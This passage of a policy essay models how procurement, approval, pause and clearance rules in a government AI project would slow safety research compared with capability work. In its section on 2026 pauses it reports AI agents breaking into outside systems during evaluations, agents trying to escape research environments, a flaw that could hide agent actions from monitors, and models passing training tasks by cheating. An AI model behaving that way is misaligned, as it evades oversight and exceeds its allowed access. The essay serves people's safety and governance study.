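| No friction, but a one-year pause from year 2 | Year 5 | 50 | 50 |

In the simple safety-margin model, friction that didn't slow safety work was clearly helpful. Here it leaves the project with 56 units instead of 80, because the delay uses up most of the lead before the most productive period. A deliberate pause at year 2 also comes too early and does even worse, so a pause is no better than friction if it is timed badly enough.

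The example assumes that the unhindered project would use its lead to delay deployment. If it deployed the model at once, it would have only 40 units, fewer than the project with friction. It would need to pause for about two months to match that project. Anyone who doubts that a private company would pause that long while ahead of its competitors therefore has less reason to worry about friction.

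The rival's date may also depend on the project. A rival that mostly copies the leader might stay a year behind, so with friction of 1.2 it would arrive at year 5.8. By then the project would have about 73 units, only 7 fewer than without friction. If friction did not slow safety work, the project would have 88. Friction is therefore most harmful when rivals progress independently.

Real leads are probably shorter than a year. Bostrom puts the current lead at "a small number of months" and says it is unclear which developer holds it. If an unhindered project would take four years and arrive three months before its rival, even mild friction could use up the whole lead, since a slowdown factor of about 1.06 would be enough.

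### Restraint by one developer or several

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls deliberate slowing "capability restraint". He thinks safe development depends on it, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. He argues that safety research would take time even if AI systems did most of it. He also supports "building the brakes", which means giving developers and governments the means to stop if they find strong evidence of danger.

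A single developer can restrain itself without anyone's permission. It can burn a lead, which means using its advantage to work on safety while staying ahead, as the unhindered project in the example does from year 4 to year 5. This delay can last only as long as the lead. A developer can also drop out of the race and fall behind, perhaps while publishing safety research for others to use, but the other developers remain free to continue.

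Carlsmith also considers collective restraint through national regulation, treaties or agreements between developers. He is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country and thinks international restraint is the hardest to achieve. But he doubts that an AI race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other side does. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to go slowly if the other does.

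In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose the country values a world order it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, something in between at 0.75, and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, getting there first is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.2. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth about 0.68. The country should therefore do whatever it expects its rival to do. He adds that real governments may misjudge the danger, and one that sees no danger may rush whatever it expects its rival to do.

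Friction is probably a poor way to persuade a rival to hold back. Chinese officials who saw a slow American project could reasonably expect the president to remove the obstacles as soon as China came close to catching up. An announced pause with inspectors in the data centres would be more convincing, because it would show that the Americans were willing to stop.

Restraint also has to leave room for the safety research that needs the extra time. Carlsmith points out that shutting down almost all AI development ignores this problem. Any workable rule has to let alignment researchers experiment on capable models while forbidding other work on them. That distinction is hard to make even deliberately, and purchasing and clearance rules aren't designed to make it.

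Carlsmith's main worries about international restraint are that it would concentrate power, because whoever enforces it has to control AI development everywhere, and that it might give authoritarian governments an advantage. He accepts that these drawbacks could outweigh the benefits of some forms of restraint even while serious risk from AI remains.

### How a pause can do harm

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The list is headed "Theory of second best", an economics term for choosing well when the ideal option isn't available.

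Friction can also cause several of these harms. Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, and state risks last longer. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the delay, so capabilities jump when it ends and people have no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. Badly designed rules may also turn deliberate slowing into friction by producing "safety theater", where staff fill in forms instead of reducing risk.

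Other harms on the list come from the politics of a pause. Campaigners who warn of a catastrophe that doesn't happen may lose credibility. Some may become violent, or the AI companies may organise against them and push safety researchers aside. Friction mostly avoids these harms because nobody campaigns for slow purchasing. But friction may use up people's patience, so a president who has already waited two years for permits may be less willing to approve a six-month pause, even if the case for it is strong.

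A pause might also never end. Bostrom describes how decision-makers could keep postponing a launch, each time for reasons that seem sensible. Competition would normally prevent this, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. A government project without close rivals would be one such developer. Partly for this reason, he finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to pause, which needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He expects a government moratorium to carry more risk of bureaucracy and of a shift towards military uses, especially if it exempts national security work.

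### The pauses of 2026

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their hacking ability, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones.

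These evaluations are safety work, so the pause stopped some of the work it was supposed to protect. Anthropic had a good reason, because the tests had become dangerous. By 31 August both kinds of evaluation were running again. Outside testers now have to seal and check the test environment, tell the model which targets are in scope, and monitor it in real time. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the same date, but some environments still needed manual review or a better automatic monitor.

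Anthropic had made a larger change in April, before the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and repaired those environments before using them again. These measures come close to planned slowing, because they had a definite target and a condition for ending, and staff used the time to fix the problem.

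In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Stricter security rules applied to evaluation as well as training. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, the company's newest model, were still waiting for engineers to move them into more secure environments.

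OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. In the safety-margin model, this keeps the slowdown factor lower for safety work than for capability work, even though both have to wait. An ordinary government queue would need a similar priority rule to achieve this.

A further halt began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the halt covered evaluation as well as training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. The quote doesn't mention evaluation, but evaluating a model requires running it, so internal evaluations probably restarted at about the same time.

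OpenAI used the 11 days to let teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which the company then closed. OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough to resume training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by October, when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause is easy to end, perhaps too easy, when only the developer can check whether the condition for ending it has been met.

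The evaluators got some use out of these halts. In a later post, Anthropic admits that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added evaluations that test for the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. But the cases complicate Bostrom's hope for very rapid progress right after AGI arrives. Testing a powerful new model may be most dangerous in the first months, and researchers may have to secure their laboratories before they can start. If securing them took three months of the one-year lead in the worked example, the unhindered project would finish with 70 units instead of 80, which is still far more than the 47 it would have with friction.

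### Pause rules for a government project

A government project could write its own rules for stopping. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

Any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run. They would need to go through only one intermediary, who would have no contact with the model while in that role, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would require more senior approval. The staff might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official of the executive branch would be told within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume training or extend the pause. The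 president could also order an immediate halt, for example in a diplomatic crisis.

The proposal also includes planned checkpoints for each model. These come before and after the main training run, before the project's own staff use the model, and whenever the model would get access to more data, computing power or other systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to approve it. The board would get its legal authority from Congress, and its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risks.

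On paper, these rules are deliberate slowing. They apply to particular steps and set a condition for continuing, and under them a project can stop much faster than it can restart. They also add approvals to a project that already has many. Suppose the board needs two weeks to examine a safety case but meets only every three months. A case that arrives at a random time waits about six weeks on average for a meeting. The two weeks of examination serve a safety purpose, and the six weeks of waiting are friction. Letting the board meet as soon as a case is ready would remove the wait without weakening the check.

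The delay from a check is also entirely friction if the result has no effect, either because the board approves every case or because leaders ignore its refusals. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A milder case occurred at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training environments but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Those reviews took staff time, and the environments still stayed in use longer than they should have.

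It also matters how much the board learns from a check. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe passes a test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. If the board thinks both risks are equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the risk is the lower one only from 50 to 53 percent. If the alternatives are 10 and 95 percent, a pass raises it to about 95 percent. Such a test is worth a long delay when a system might be extremely dangerous, but repeating it for every small extension of access is hard to justify.

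Some useful checks are ongoing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. If computing power were the only limit, this would slow the monitored work by a factor of about 1.2, the same as the friction in the worked example. The company chose this overhead for safety reasons, so it isn't friction, but it still applies to safety experiments that use the same models and uses up some of a lead.

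The hardest problem for Hastings-Woodhouse's rules is that researchers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. She accepts this and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. But the pause can end only if safety researchers learn enough to write the safety case, and they may need to work with the new model to do so. Her rules would let the board approve internal use for some purposes and not others, so it could give safety researchers access while denying it to everyone else. If the board also denied access to safety researchers, it could block the research needed to write the safety case.

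## Approvals, purchasing and access to computing power

A government project can't test a model until it has bought computing power and hired testers. Suppose a US agency running such a project gets two requests in the same week. The capability team wants a $1 billion computing cluster, which the project will build and use over 24 months. The safety team wants to pay an outside company $600,000 to spend three months testing whether a new model can break into computer networks. Both requests go through the same stages, leaving aside staff vetting.

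### From request to signed contract

The agency first has to define what it needs. For the cluster, this is mostly a list of chips, power supplies and delivery dates. The evaluation is harder to describe in advance because good testers change their plans when a model does something unexpected.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Officials said they had too little access to data scientists and engineers who could help them write requirements and judge offers. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, struggled to find good criteria for comparing bidders. The department's leaders said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because of market research and an approval process that can last a year.

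The agency then needs money, and it can spend only what Congress has appropriated. GAO reports that Congress recently provided about $1.7 billion for AI efforts across the government. The cluster would take more than half of that and would probably need its own line in the budget. A request that misses one year's budget may have to wait for the next. The agency may be able to pay for the evaluation from money it already has, so this stage probably delays the cluster far more than the evaluation.

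After that, the agency invites offers. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measures the time from the invitation to the signed contract at the Defense Department in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. The median times were:

| Value | New stand-alone contract | Order under an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $10 million | 90 days | 18 days |
| $10 million to under $50 million | 132 days | 76 days |
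| $50 million to under $250 million | 213 days | 134 days |
| $250 million or more | 322 days | 129 days |

Orders are faster because the two sides have already agreed on general terms. The figures leave out purchases of $250,000 or less. They also leave out the planning before the invitation, so the full wait is longer. Older figures for several agencies from Federal News Network show a similar pattern, from 54 days for contracts under $1 million to 308 days for those of $100 million or more.

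How long a purchase takes also depends on its type. In the defence data, the median was 137 days for research and development but 25 for information technology. Stand-alone contracts with a fixed price took 77 days, while those that reimburse the contractor's costs took 209, partly because they were larger on average. Agencies can agree to reimburse costs when they can't define the work well enough to fix a price. A cluster of standard chips might count as information technology at a fixed price, and an open-ended safety study might count as research with reimbursed costs. A small safety contract therefore won't necessarily move faster than a large order for chips.

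Congress lets agencies award contracts without full competition in set circumstances, because competition can be infeasible or conflict with other aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*. The agency has to justify its choice, and more senior officials have to approve it as the price rises. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), an update to the main federal purchasing rules, sets the approval thresholds at $900,000, $20 million and $90 million, with $150 million as the highest threshold for the Defense Department. The evaluation's price is below the lowest threshold, and the cluster's is far above the highest.

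A losing bidder can protest the agency's choice. GAO (2025) received 1,688 such cases in fiscal year 2025, including a few claims for costs and requests to reconsider, and decided every protest within 100 days. It upheld 14 percent of the protests it decided on their merits, but challengers got some form of relief in 52 percent of cases because agencies often correct a decision before GAO rules on it. A protest filed early enough also stops work on the contract automatically. The cluster purchase is more likely to be protested, since few companies would pay lawyers to fight over $600,000.

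### Security authorization

After signing a contract for an AI system, an agency still needs approval to use it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, tells agencies in its guidance to obtain an authorization to operate before they deploy an AI system. This authorization is an official's formal decision that the system is secure enough for its intended use.

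MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies* quotes an Agriculture Department official who told a conference that federal agencies take an average of 210 days to grant an authority to operate (ATO). He said his own department had done it in as little as two months in some cases. An OMB official at the conference described one cause of delay: "Nobody ever says no, but nobody ever says 'yes'." The 210-day figure appears to be unaudited. For *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data on approval times and found none.

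Approval can be faster for cloud services, which go through a central programme called FedRAMP. GSA (2025), the agency that runs it, says it has cut authorization times from an average of over a year to about five weeks. FedRAMP (2025) gives a typical review time of under five weeks for services in its queue, which probably excludes the work a company does before joining the queue.

An authorization covers the software, a particular mission and the people who carry it out. Carroll points out that the same software needs a separate authorization when other staff use it for another mission. One authorization might therefore cover a cluster through years of similar training runs, while an outside tester who brings her own hacking tools could need a new one for each job. She could avoid much of this if the agency let her work inside a system it had already authorized for testing.

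### Why a fixed wait weighs more on short projects

If the work itself takes d months and approval takes a months, the slowdown factor is

(d + a) / d = 1 + a/d

A project with 24 months of work and 6 months of approval takes 1.25 times as long as the work alone. A project with 3 months of work and 3 months of approval takes twice as long as the work alone, even though the wait is 3 months shorter. If AI systems speed up the research itself, the same wait lengthens a project by a larger factor.

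The defence medians and the 210-day estimate give a rough idea of the factors for the two requests:

| Route | Evaluation (3 months) | Cluster (24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing contract | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| New contract | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| New contract, then a 210-day authorization | 4.3 | 1.7 |

If each request took the two years that officials at Veterans Affairs mentioned, the factors would be 9 and 2. But most of the difference disappears when both teams can order under existing contracts, because small orders go through much faster than large ones. The evaluation is therefore at a disadvantage mainly when it needs a new contract and a new authorization.

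These factors apply to single projects, and a team's factor may be lower. A safety researcher waiting for one contract can analyse the results of an earlier study. If she always has something equally useful to do, each result arrives late but she gets about as much done in a year. The delay does much more harm when her next step depends on the missing result, or when the project will release the model before the result arrives.

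### Overlapping and recurring delays

Approvals add up when each study depends on the one before, as with the twelve serial experiments earlier. Four three-month studies that each need a three-month approval take 24 months instead of 12, a slowdown factor of 2. A 12-month training programme with a single three-month approval takes 15 months, a factor of 1.25. In general, if work that takes D months stops for n approvals of a months each, the factor is 1 + n·a/D.

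The studies would also take only 15 months if the team could get each approval while the previous study was still running. To allow this, the approving office would have to accept a plan written before anyone knew the previous result. It could do so by approving a purpose and a budget, such as a year of testing for hacking ability, and letting the researchers choose the tests.

A standing contract does much the same for purchasing. The agency agrees on general terms with an evaluator once, then places an order for each study. In GAO's defence data, setting up such a contract took about 135 days when it was worth less than $50 million. At 18 days per order, contracting for four studies would take about 207 days in total, compared with 360 days for four stand-alone contracts. A standing contract would save a little time even for two studies.

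The drawback of using an existing contract is that its terms may not fit the new work. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency sought an AI tool to help communities plan for disasters. Officials said they used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet key deadlines. The existing contract didn't let them require the vendor to keep testing and improving the tool's planning features after the award. The faster purchase therefore came with less evaluation, and the same could easily happen with other rushed AI projects.

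Much of the cluster's delay can overlap with other work. Security staff can prepare the authorization while builders install the chips, which could bring the factor of 1.7 in the table back towards 1.4. Capability researchers can also improve their training methods on the old chips while they wait.

### Why purchasing could slow capability work more

The calculations so far mostly suggest that friction slows safety work more than capability work. But frontier training requires enormous purchases, and government handles the largest purchases most slowly. The gap in waiting times has also widened. Between 2019 and 2022, the median wait for defence contracts and orders of $50 million or more rose from 185 to 255 days, while the median for smaller ones fell from 36 to 29.

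Large contracts also give losing bidders more reason to challenge the award. In one recent case, the Air Force bought satellite terminals from a company that bid about $180 million. A rival that bid about $300 million protested that the winner's product lacked a certification the Air Force had required. GAO upheld the protest and recommended a new evaluation or a new competition. The Air Force refused, saying the cost and delay would harm national security. A government AI project might well make the same argument about its cluster, so legal challenges may delay capability work less than the rules suggest.

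A delayed cluster can also hold up much more work than a delayed evaluation. If a new model needs twice as many chips as the project owns, the capability team can't train it at full size until more chips arrive, but the safety team can keep studying existing models.

Capability research also includes many small experiments. Before a large training run, engineers test changes to the data and training method on smaller models, and they often need the result of one test to choose the next. If the project required separate approval for each test, capability researchers would face the same recurring delays as the safety team. The factor of 2 for short studies therefore suggests slower safety work only if short, separately approved projects make up a larger share of safety work than of capability work. That seems likely for outside evaluations, but less so for research by the project's own staff.

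Small safety contracts may also qualify for simpler rules. Under the FAR Council's limits, in force since October 2025, agencies can use simplified procedures for most purchases up to $350,000, and for certain commercial products and services up to $9 million. The limit for the simplest purchases is generally $15,000, but an agency head can raise it for universities and non-profit research institutes. The $350,000 limit rises to $1 million for work in the United States that the agency head decides will support defence against cyber, nuclear, biological or chemical attack, which could arguably include evaluating a model's hacking ability.

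The factors in the table are 1.2 for safety and 1.4 for capability when the evaluation uses an existing contract and the cluster needs a new one. If these factors held for all the work on each side, safety researchers in the earlier model would complete about 48 units by the time the dangerous level arrived, compared with 40 without friction. They would complete about 29 if the evaluation also needed a new contract. A safety team might therefore protect more of its progress by setting up a standing contract before it has anything to test than by campaigning for faster purchasing in general.

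OMB (2026) has begun to publish a complete rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, and wants it judged by whether agencies can "deliver capability faster". According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), four of the twelve planned proposed rules are out so far, and interim versions have been in use since 2025. Under one proposal, according to the National Law Review, agencies could make purchases up to the simplified acquisition threshold without posting the request publicly, if they ask either one supplier or at least three. That would help small safety contracts in particular.

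### Evidence from Fast Grants

Fast Grants, a private programme that funded COVID-19 research in 2020, offers some evidence about what happens to small research projects when approval is very quick. It was based at George Mason University and began about ten days after its founders had the idea. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, reviewers decided on grants of $10,000 to $500,000 within 48 hours. By comparison, a successful proposal to the National Institutes of Health typically goes through three phases of review, and 10 to 20 scientists and officials assess it.

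The founders later asked recipients how much the grant had accelerated their work. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 32 percent said by "a few months", and 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant. The second group included the developers of SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale, who couldn't get timely money from their own school of public health. A six-month project that waits three months for money has a slowdown factor of 1.5. The factor is infinite for a project that never happens, so averaging the delays on completed projects can badly understate the harm.

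The survey has serious limits. The published results for one question cover 81 recipients, whereas RealKM (2021) counts more than 260 grants. Everyone who answered had received money, probably felt grateful and had to guess what would have happened without it. The survey had no comparison group, although the programme received 4,000 serious applications in its first week and could in principle have tracked the scientists it rejected. Someone else might have done some of the work that recipients said wouldn't have happened without the money.

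The founders also chose projects for which speed was especially valuable. Applicants had to be working on COVID-19 already, and their research had to be able to help within six months. Safety researchers testing a model before its release are in a similar position, but those with a ten-year theoretical project aren't. Since the programme paid only for small projects, the survey can't show whether slow approval harms small projects more than large ones. It shows at most that slow funding can stop useful small projects, which is still a reason to worry about safety research by outside groups.

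More than 55 percent of respondents to the same survey said they spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications. A researcher who loses exactly a quarter of her hours needs about 1.33 times as long for any project, whereas a fixed wait delays short projects proportionally more. Paperwork may still hurt small teams more, because a billion-dollar training programme can hire people to fill in its forms, while three interpretability researchers probably have to do it themselves.

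### Dividing the computing power

Once the cluster is running, the project has to decide who uses it. In a company, executives usually set computing budgets for the main research areas, managers divide those budgets among teams, and scheduling software starts jobs according to priority. A government project could work the same way, under a director who answers to the officials funding it. Congress could also use the law that pays for the cluster to reserve a share of its computing power for safety work. A director under pressure would then find it harder to take that share away, but also harder to increase it quickly if a test revealed a new danger.

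For safety teams, the wait for computing power matters as much as the amount they get. Suppose the project has 10,000 chips, and a training run needs all of them for 120 days. An interpretability researcher wants 100 chips for a week. If she asks at a random point during the run and has to wait for it to finish, she waits 60 days on average. Her week of work then takes 67 days, a slowdown factor of about 9.6. She could face this delay even with a generous share of the year's computing, if she received all of it between training runs.

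If the project instead keeps 200 chips free for safety work, two experiments of this size can run at any time. The training run then takes about 122 days, which is two or three days longer, assuming its speed depends only on the number of chips. The safety team can complete about 34 week-long experiments during the run. The project seems to have little reason to refuse this unless a rival is only days behind.

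Alignment research can require more chips than interpretability work. If researchers need 2,000 chips to retrain large models, reserving them permanently lengthens the new model's training run from 120 days to 150. A director who wants that model soon will probably object to the extra month, even if he was happy to give the interpretability team its 200 chips. The lab could reduce the delay by lending the reserved chips to the training run whenever the safety team doesn't need them, provided the team can take them back within hours.

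## Security clearance and secrecy

A safety researcher with a hundred chips reserved for her still can't do her work if she isn't allowed to access the model. In a government project, the newest model's weights and training methods would probably be classified, so staff would need security clearance to work on them. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Leicht expects the US government to restrict access to frontier AI even while the companies stay private. Clearance requirements could therefore affect safety teams well before a government takeover.

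### Getting a clearance

Nobody can apply for a US clearance alone. An employer has to decide that a job requires classified information and request an investigation. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) divides the process that leads to a decision into three phases:

- Initiation: the applicant fills in a questionnaire about her life and gives fingerprints, and a security officer checks that the form is complete.
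- Investigation: investigators search records and, where necessary, interview people. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.
- Adjudication: an official decides from the file whether access would be clearly consistent with national security. Any doubt counts against the applicant.

A successful applicant signs a non-disclosure agreement, and automated record checks continue for as long as she keeps the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the investigations. Jay Clayton, who heads the new Super Intelligence Force, also sets clearance policy as director of national intelligence, so he could probably speed up clearances for AI staff.

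Under the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, contractors must request as few clearances as they can and must not build up a reserve of cleared employees. This suits a capability team that knows in January which engineers it will need for a December training run much better than an evaluator who discovers in her second week of testing that she needs a virologist. A foreseeable need is enough to justify a clearance, so she could have named a virologist in a standing contract, but only if she had anticipated needing one.

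### Processing times

A contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, according to DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site. Initiation takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance, which is one level lower, takes 197 days. Other official figures look quite different:

| Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
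|---|---|---|
| Contractors, all cases, latest figures | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| All personnel, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |

The middle row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). The bottom row comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which groups positions by risk, with Top Secret in the high-risk group and Secret in the moderate-risk group. According to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), the government-wide averages are lower partly because they include a very large number of military recruits. An AI laboratory working under contract should probably expect times closer to the contractor figures.

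Averages that leave out the slowest tenth of cases also understate the wait. DCSA's high-risk investigations recently averaged 67 days for the fastest 90 percent and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days, not counting adjudication. People who have lived abroad or have foreign relatives probably fall in the slowest tenth more often, because investigators have more to check. Many AI researchers fit that description even when they are US citizens.

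The average time for high-risk cases across all personnel fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, but the target is 75, and DCSA's backlog of investigations has started to grow again. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the effect on the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, which is trying to rebuild its workforce after last year's cuts.

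AI may shorten the process further. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official describing the use of AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Even if AI cut the investigation time to zero, a contractor would still wait 146 days for a Top Secret clearance unless adjudication also got faster.

All the older figures are somewhat suspect. GAO checked data from the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found that 86 percent of the timeliness figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Much of what officials told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the waits. Most of the errors came from one faulty method of calculation, which officials say they have since corrected.

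### Citizenship and temporary access

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) allows only US citizens to get a clearance, with narrow exceptions. An agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project if investigators can examine the last ten years of that person's life. The rules are stricter for contractors, who must show that the work is urgent and that no suitable citizen is readily available. Even then, the permission never covers Top Secret, intelligence or nuclear weapons information. If the project classified its weights as Top Secret, even a brilliant Canadian interpretability researcher at a contractor could not work on them.

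Citizens with nothing adverse on record may be able to start sooner, because DCSA or another responsible agency can grant them temporary eligibility, normally for up to a year. Non-citizens can't get it. Access to nuclear weapons information requires at least a final Secret clearance, so temporary eligibility would help someone who tests a model's hacking ability more than someone who tests its knowledge of nuclear weapons.

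Many new staff can also begin unclassified work early. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting start before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The preliminary decision that lets them start takes about 24 days for high-risk positions. They still need temporary or full eligibility before they can open classified files.

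### What a team loses

Suppose a project would take D months with the full team. A share u of the team can never get clearance, and the others wait w months before they can start. The project then takes w + D/(1 − u) months, and the slowdown factor is

w/D + 1/(1 − u)

The table compares an eight-month wait, roughly the current average for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, with a one-month wait, a guess at how long the wait might be with temporary eligibility.

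| Share who can't get clearance | 24-month project, 8-month wait | 24-month project, 1-month wait | 6-month project, 8-month wait | 6-month project, 1-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 1.04 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.15 | 2.44 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.76 | 1.47 | 2.76 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 2.04 | 3.33 | 2.17 |

For short projects, most of the harm comes from the wait for clearance, which is much like the purchasing delays. But a cleared team doesn't have to wait again for its next project, so this harm mostly happens once. The loss of staff to the citizenship rule lasts until the project can replace them, and faster processing would not prevent it.

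The formula assumes that everyone contributes equally, which is least realistic for small teams. If there is a 30 percent chance that any given person cannot be cleared, a capability group of 200 can expect to lose about 60 people, and its managers can plan for that. An interpretability team of five has about a one in six chance of losing nobody and about the same chance of losing three or more. If one of those lost is the only person who understands the team's software, the work may stop.

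The formula also leaves out any useful work people do without clearance. A safety researcher who lacks clearance can often study older or openly published models. Suppose everyone on a safety team is half as productive as usual while waiting for clearance, and the 30 percent who never get it stay at that level. A 24-month project then takes about 31.5 months, or 1.3 times as long. For a capability team that can't do any of its work outside the classified area, the factor is 1.76.

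With those two factors, safety researchers in the original model would finish about 54 units before AI reaches the dangerous level, instead of 40. Clearance would slow both kinds of work, but capability work more. This is probably the best argument that clearance rules could help, though it is weakest for research that needs the newest AI model.

### Who would lose more people

No published figures appear to compare the citizenship of safety teams and capability teams. The available data cover AI researchers in general and mostly record where they were born or educated. Such data overstate how many researchers are ineligible for a clearance, because naturalised citizens can get one.

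According to CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and China was the most common place of origin. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab, all 11 of the researchers it named were immigrants and seven were born in China. These were capability hires, so clearance rules could exclude some of the best people on capability teams too. A director who wanted to keep them might push for exceptions, and would probably push harder for the person who designed the last training run than for the person who criticised it.

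Non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. A professor who helped with a government project might therefore have to exclude more than half of her doctoral students. This would hurt the academic partners of both safety and capability teams, though frontier training relies less on such partners.

A milder version of this happened under the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how the company could not screen its users by nationality, so its own foreign employees lost access to the two restricted models along with everyone else. Administration officials had reportedly floated barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models altogether. Such a bar would apply to both safety and capability teams, but how much each lost would depend on its share of foreign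 staff, and nobody has published those figures.

The difference is clearer for people outside the laboratory. Private evaluators such as METR examine American models, and so does the UK's AI Security Institute. To work with classified weights, a private evaluator would generally need a contract or sponsor, and clearance for the organisation and each person. Foreign ownership or control could block the organisation until it found an arrangement that satisfied the government. The British institute would need an agreement between governments. Capability work has outside partners too, but many of them supply chips, buildings and electricity, and most of their staff never need to see the model's reasoning.

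### Compartments and need-to-know

A clearance makes a person eligible for classified information, but it doesn't give her access to any particular file. The 1995 order also requires a need-to-know, so someone who already holds the information has to decide that she needs it for her work. Especially sensitive programmes have their own admission procedures. In practice, these rules divide a secret project into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed in. If an official decides that an employee doesn't need access, that decision is final.

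A spy or careless employee can reveal only what is in the compartments he has entered, which makes it harder for a rival to steal a whole model. But compartments hinder work that needs several of them more than work that needs only one. Suppose a project has separate compartments for its training data, training methods, weights and incident reports. An engineer who wants the chips to run faster may need only one. A safety researcher who wants to know why the model has started cheating on tests may need all four. If each compartment's managers independently approve 80 percent of requests, the engineer gets everything he needs 80 percent of the time, and the safety researcher about 41 percent.

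Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from checking a team's work. Suppose the team's own checks catch 60 percent of the flaws in its safety tests, and outsiders would catch half of the rest. Excluding the outsiders raises the share of flaws that remain from 20 percent to 40 percent, and the team may not notice the difference. A capability team needs outsiders less, since a bad training run usually shows up in the model's scores.

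A project could recreate some of this criticism by paying two cleared teams to work separately and attack each other's results. The teams would still share an employer and probably some assumptions.

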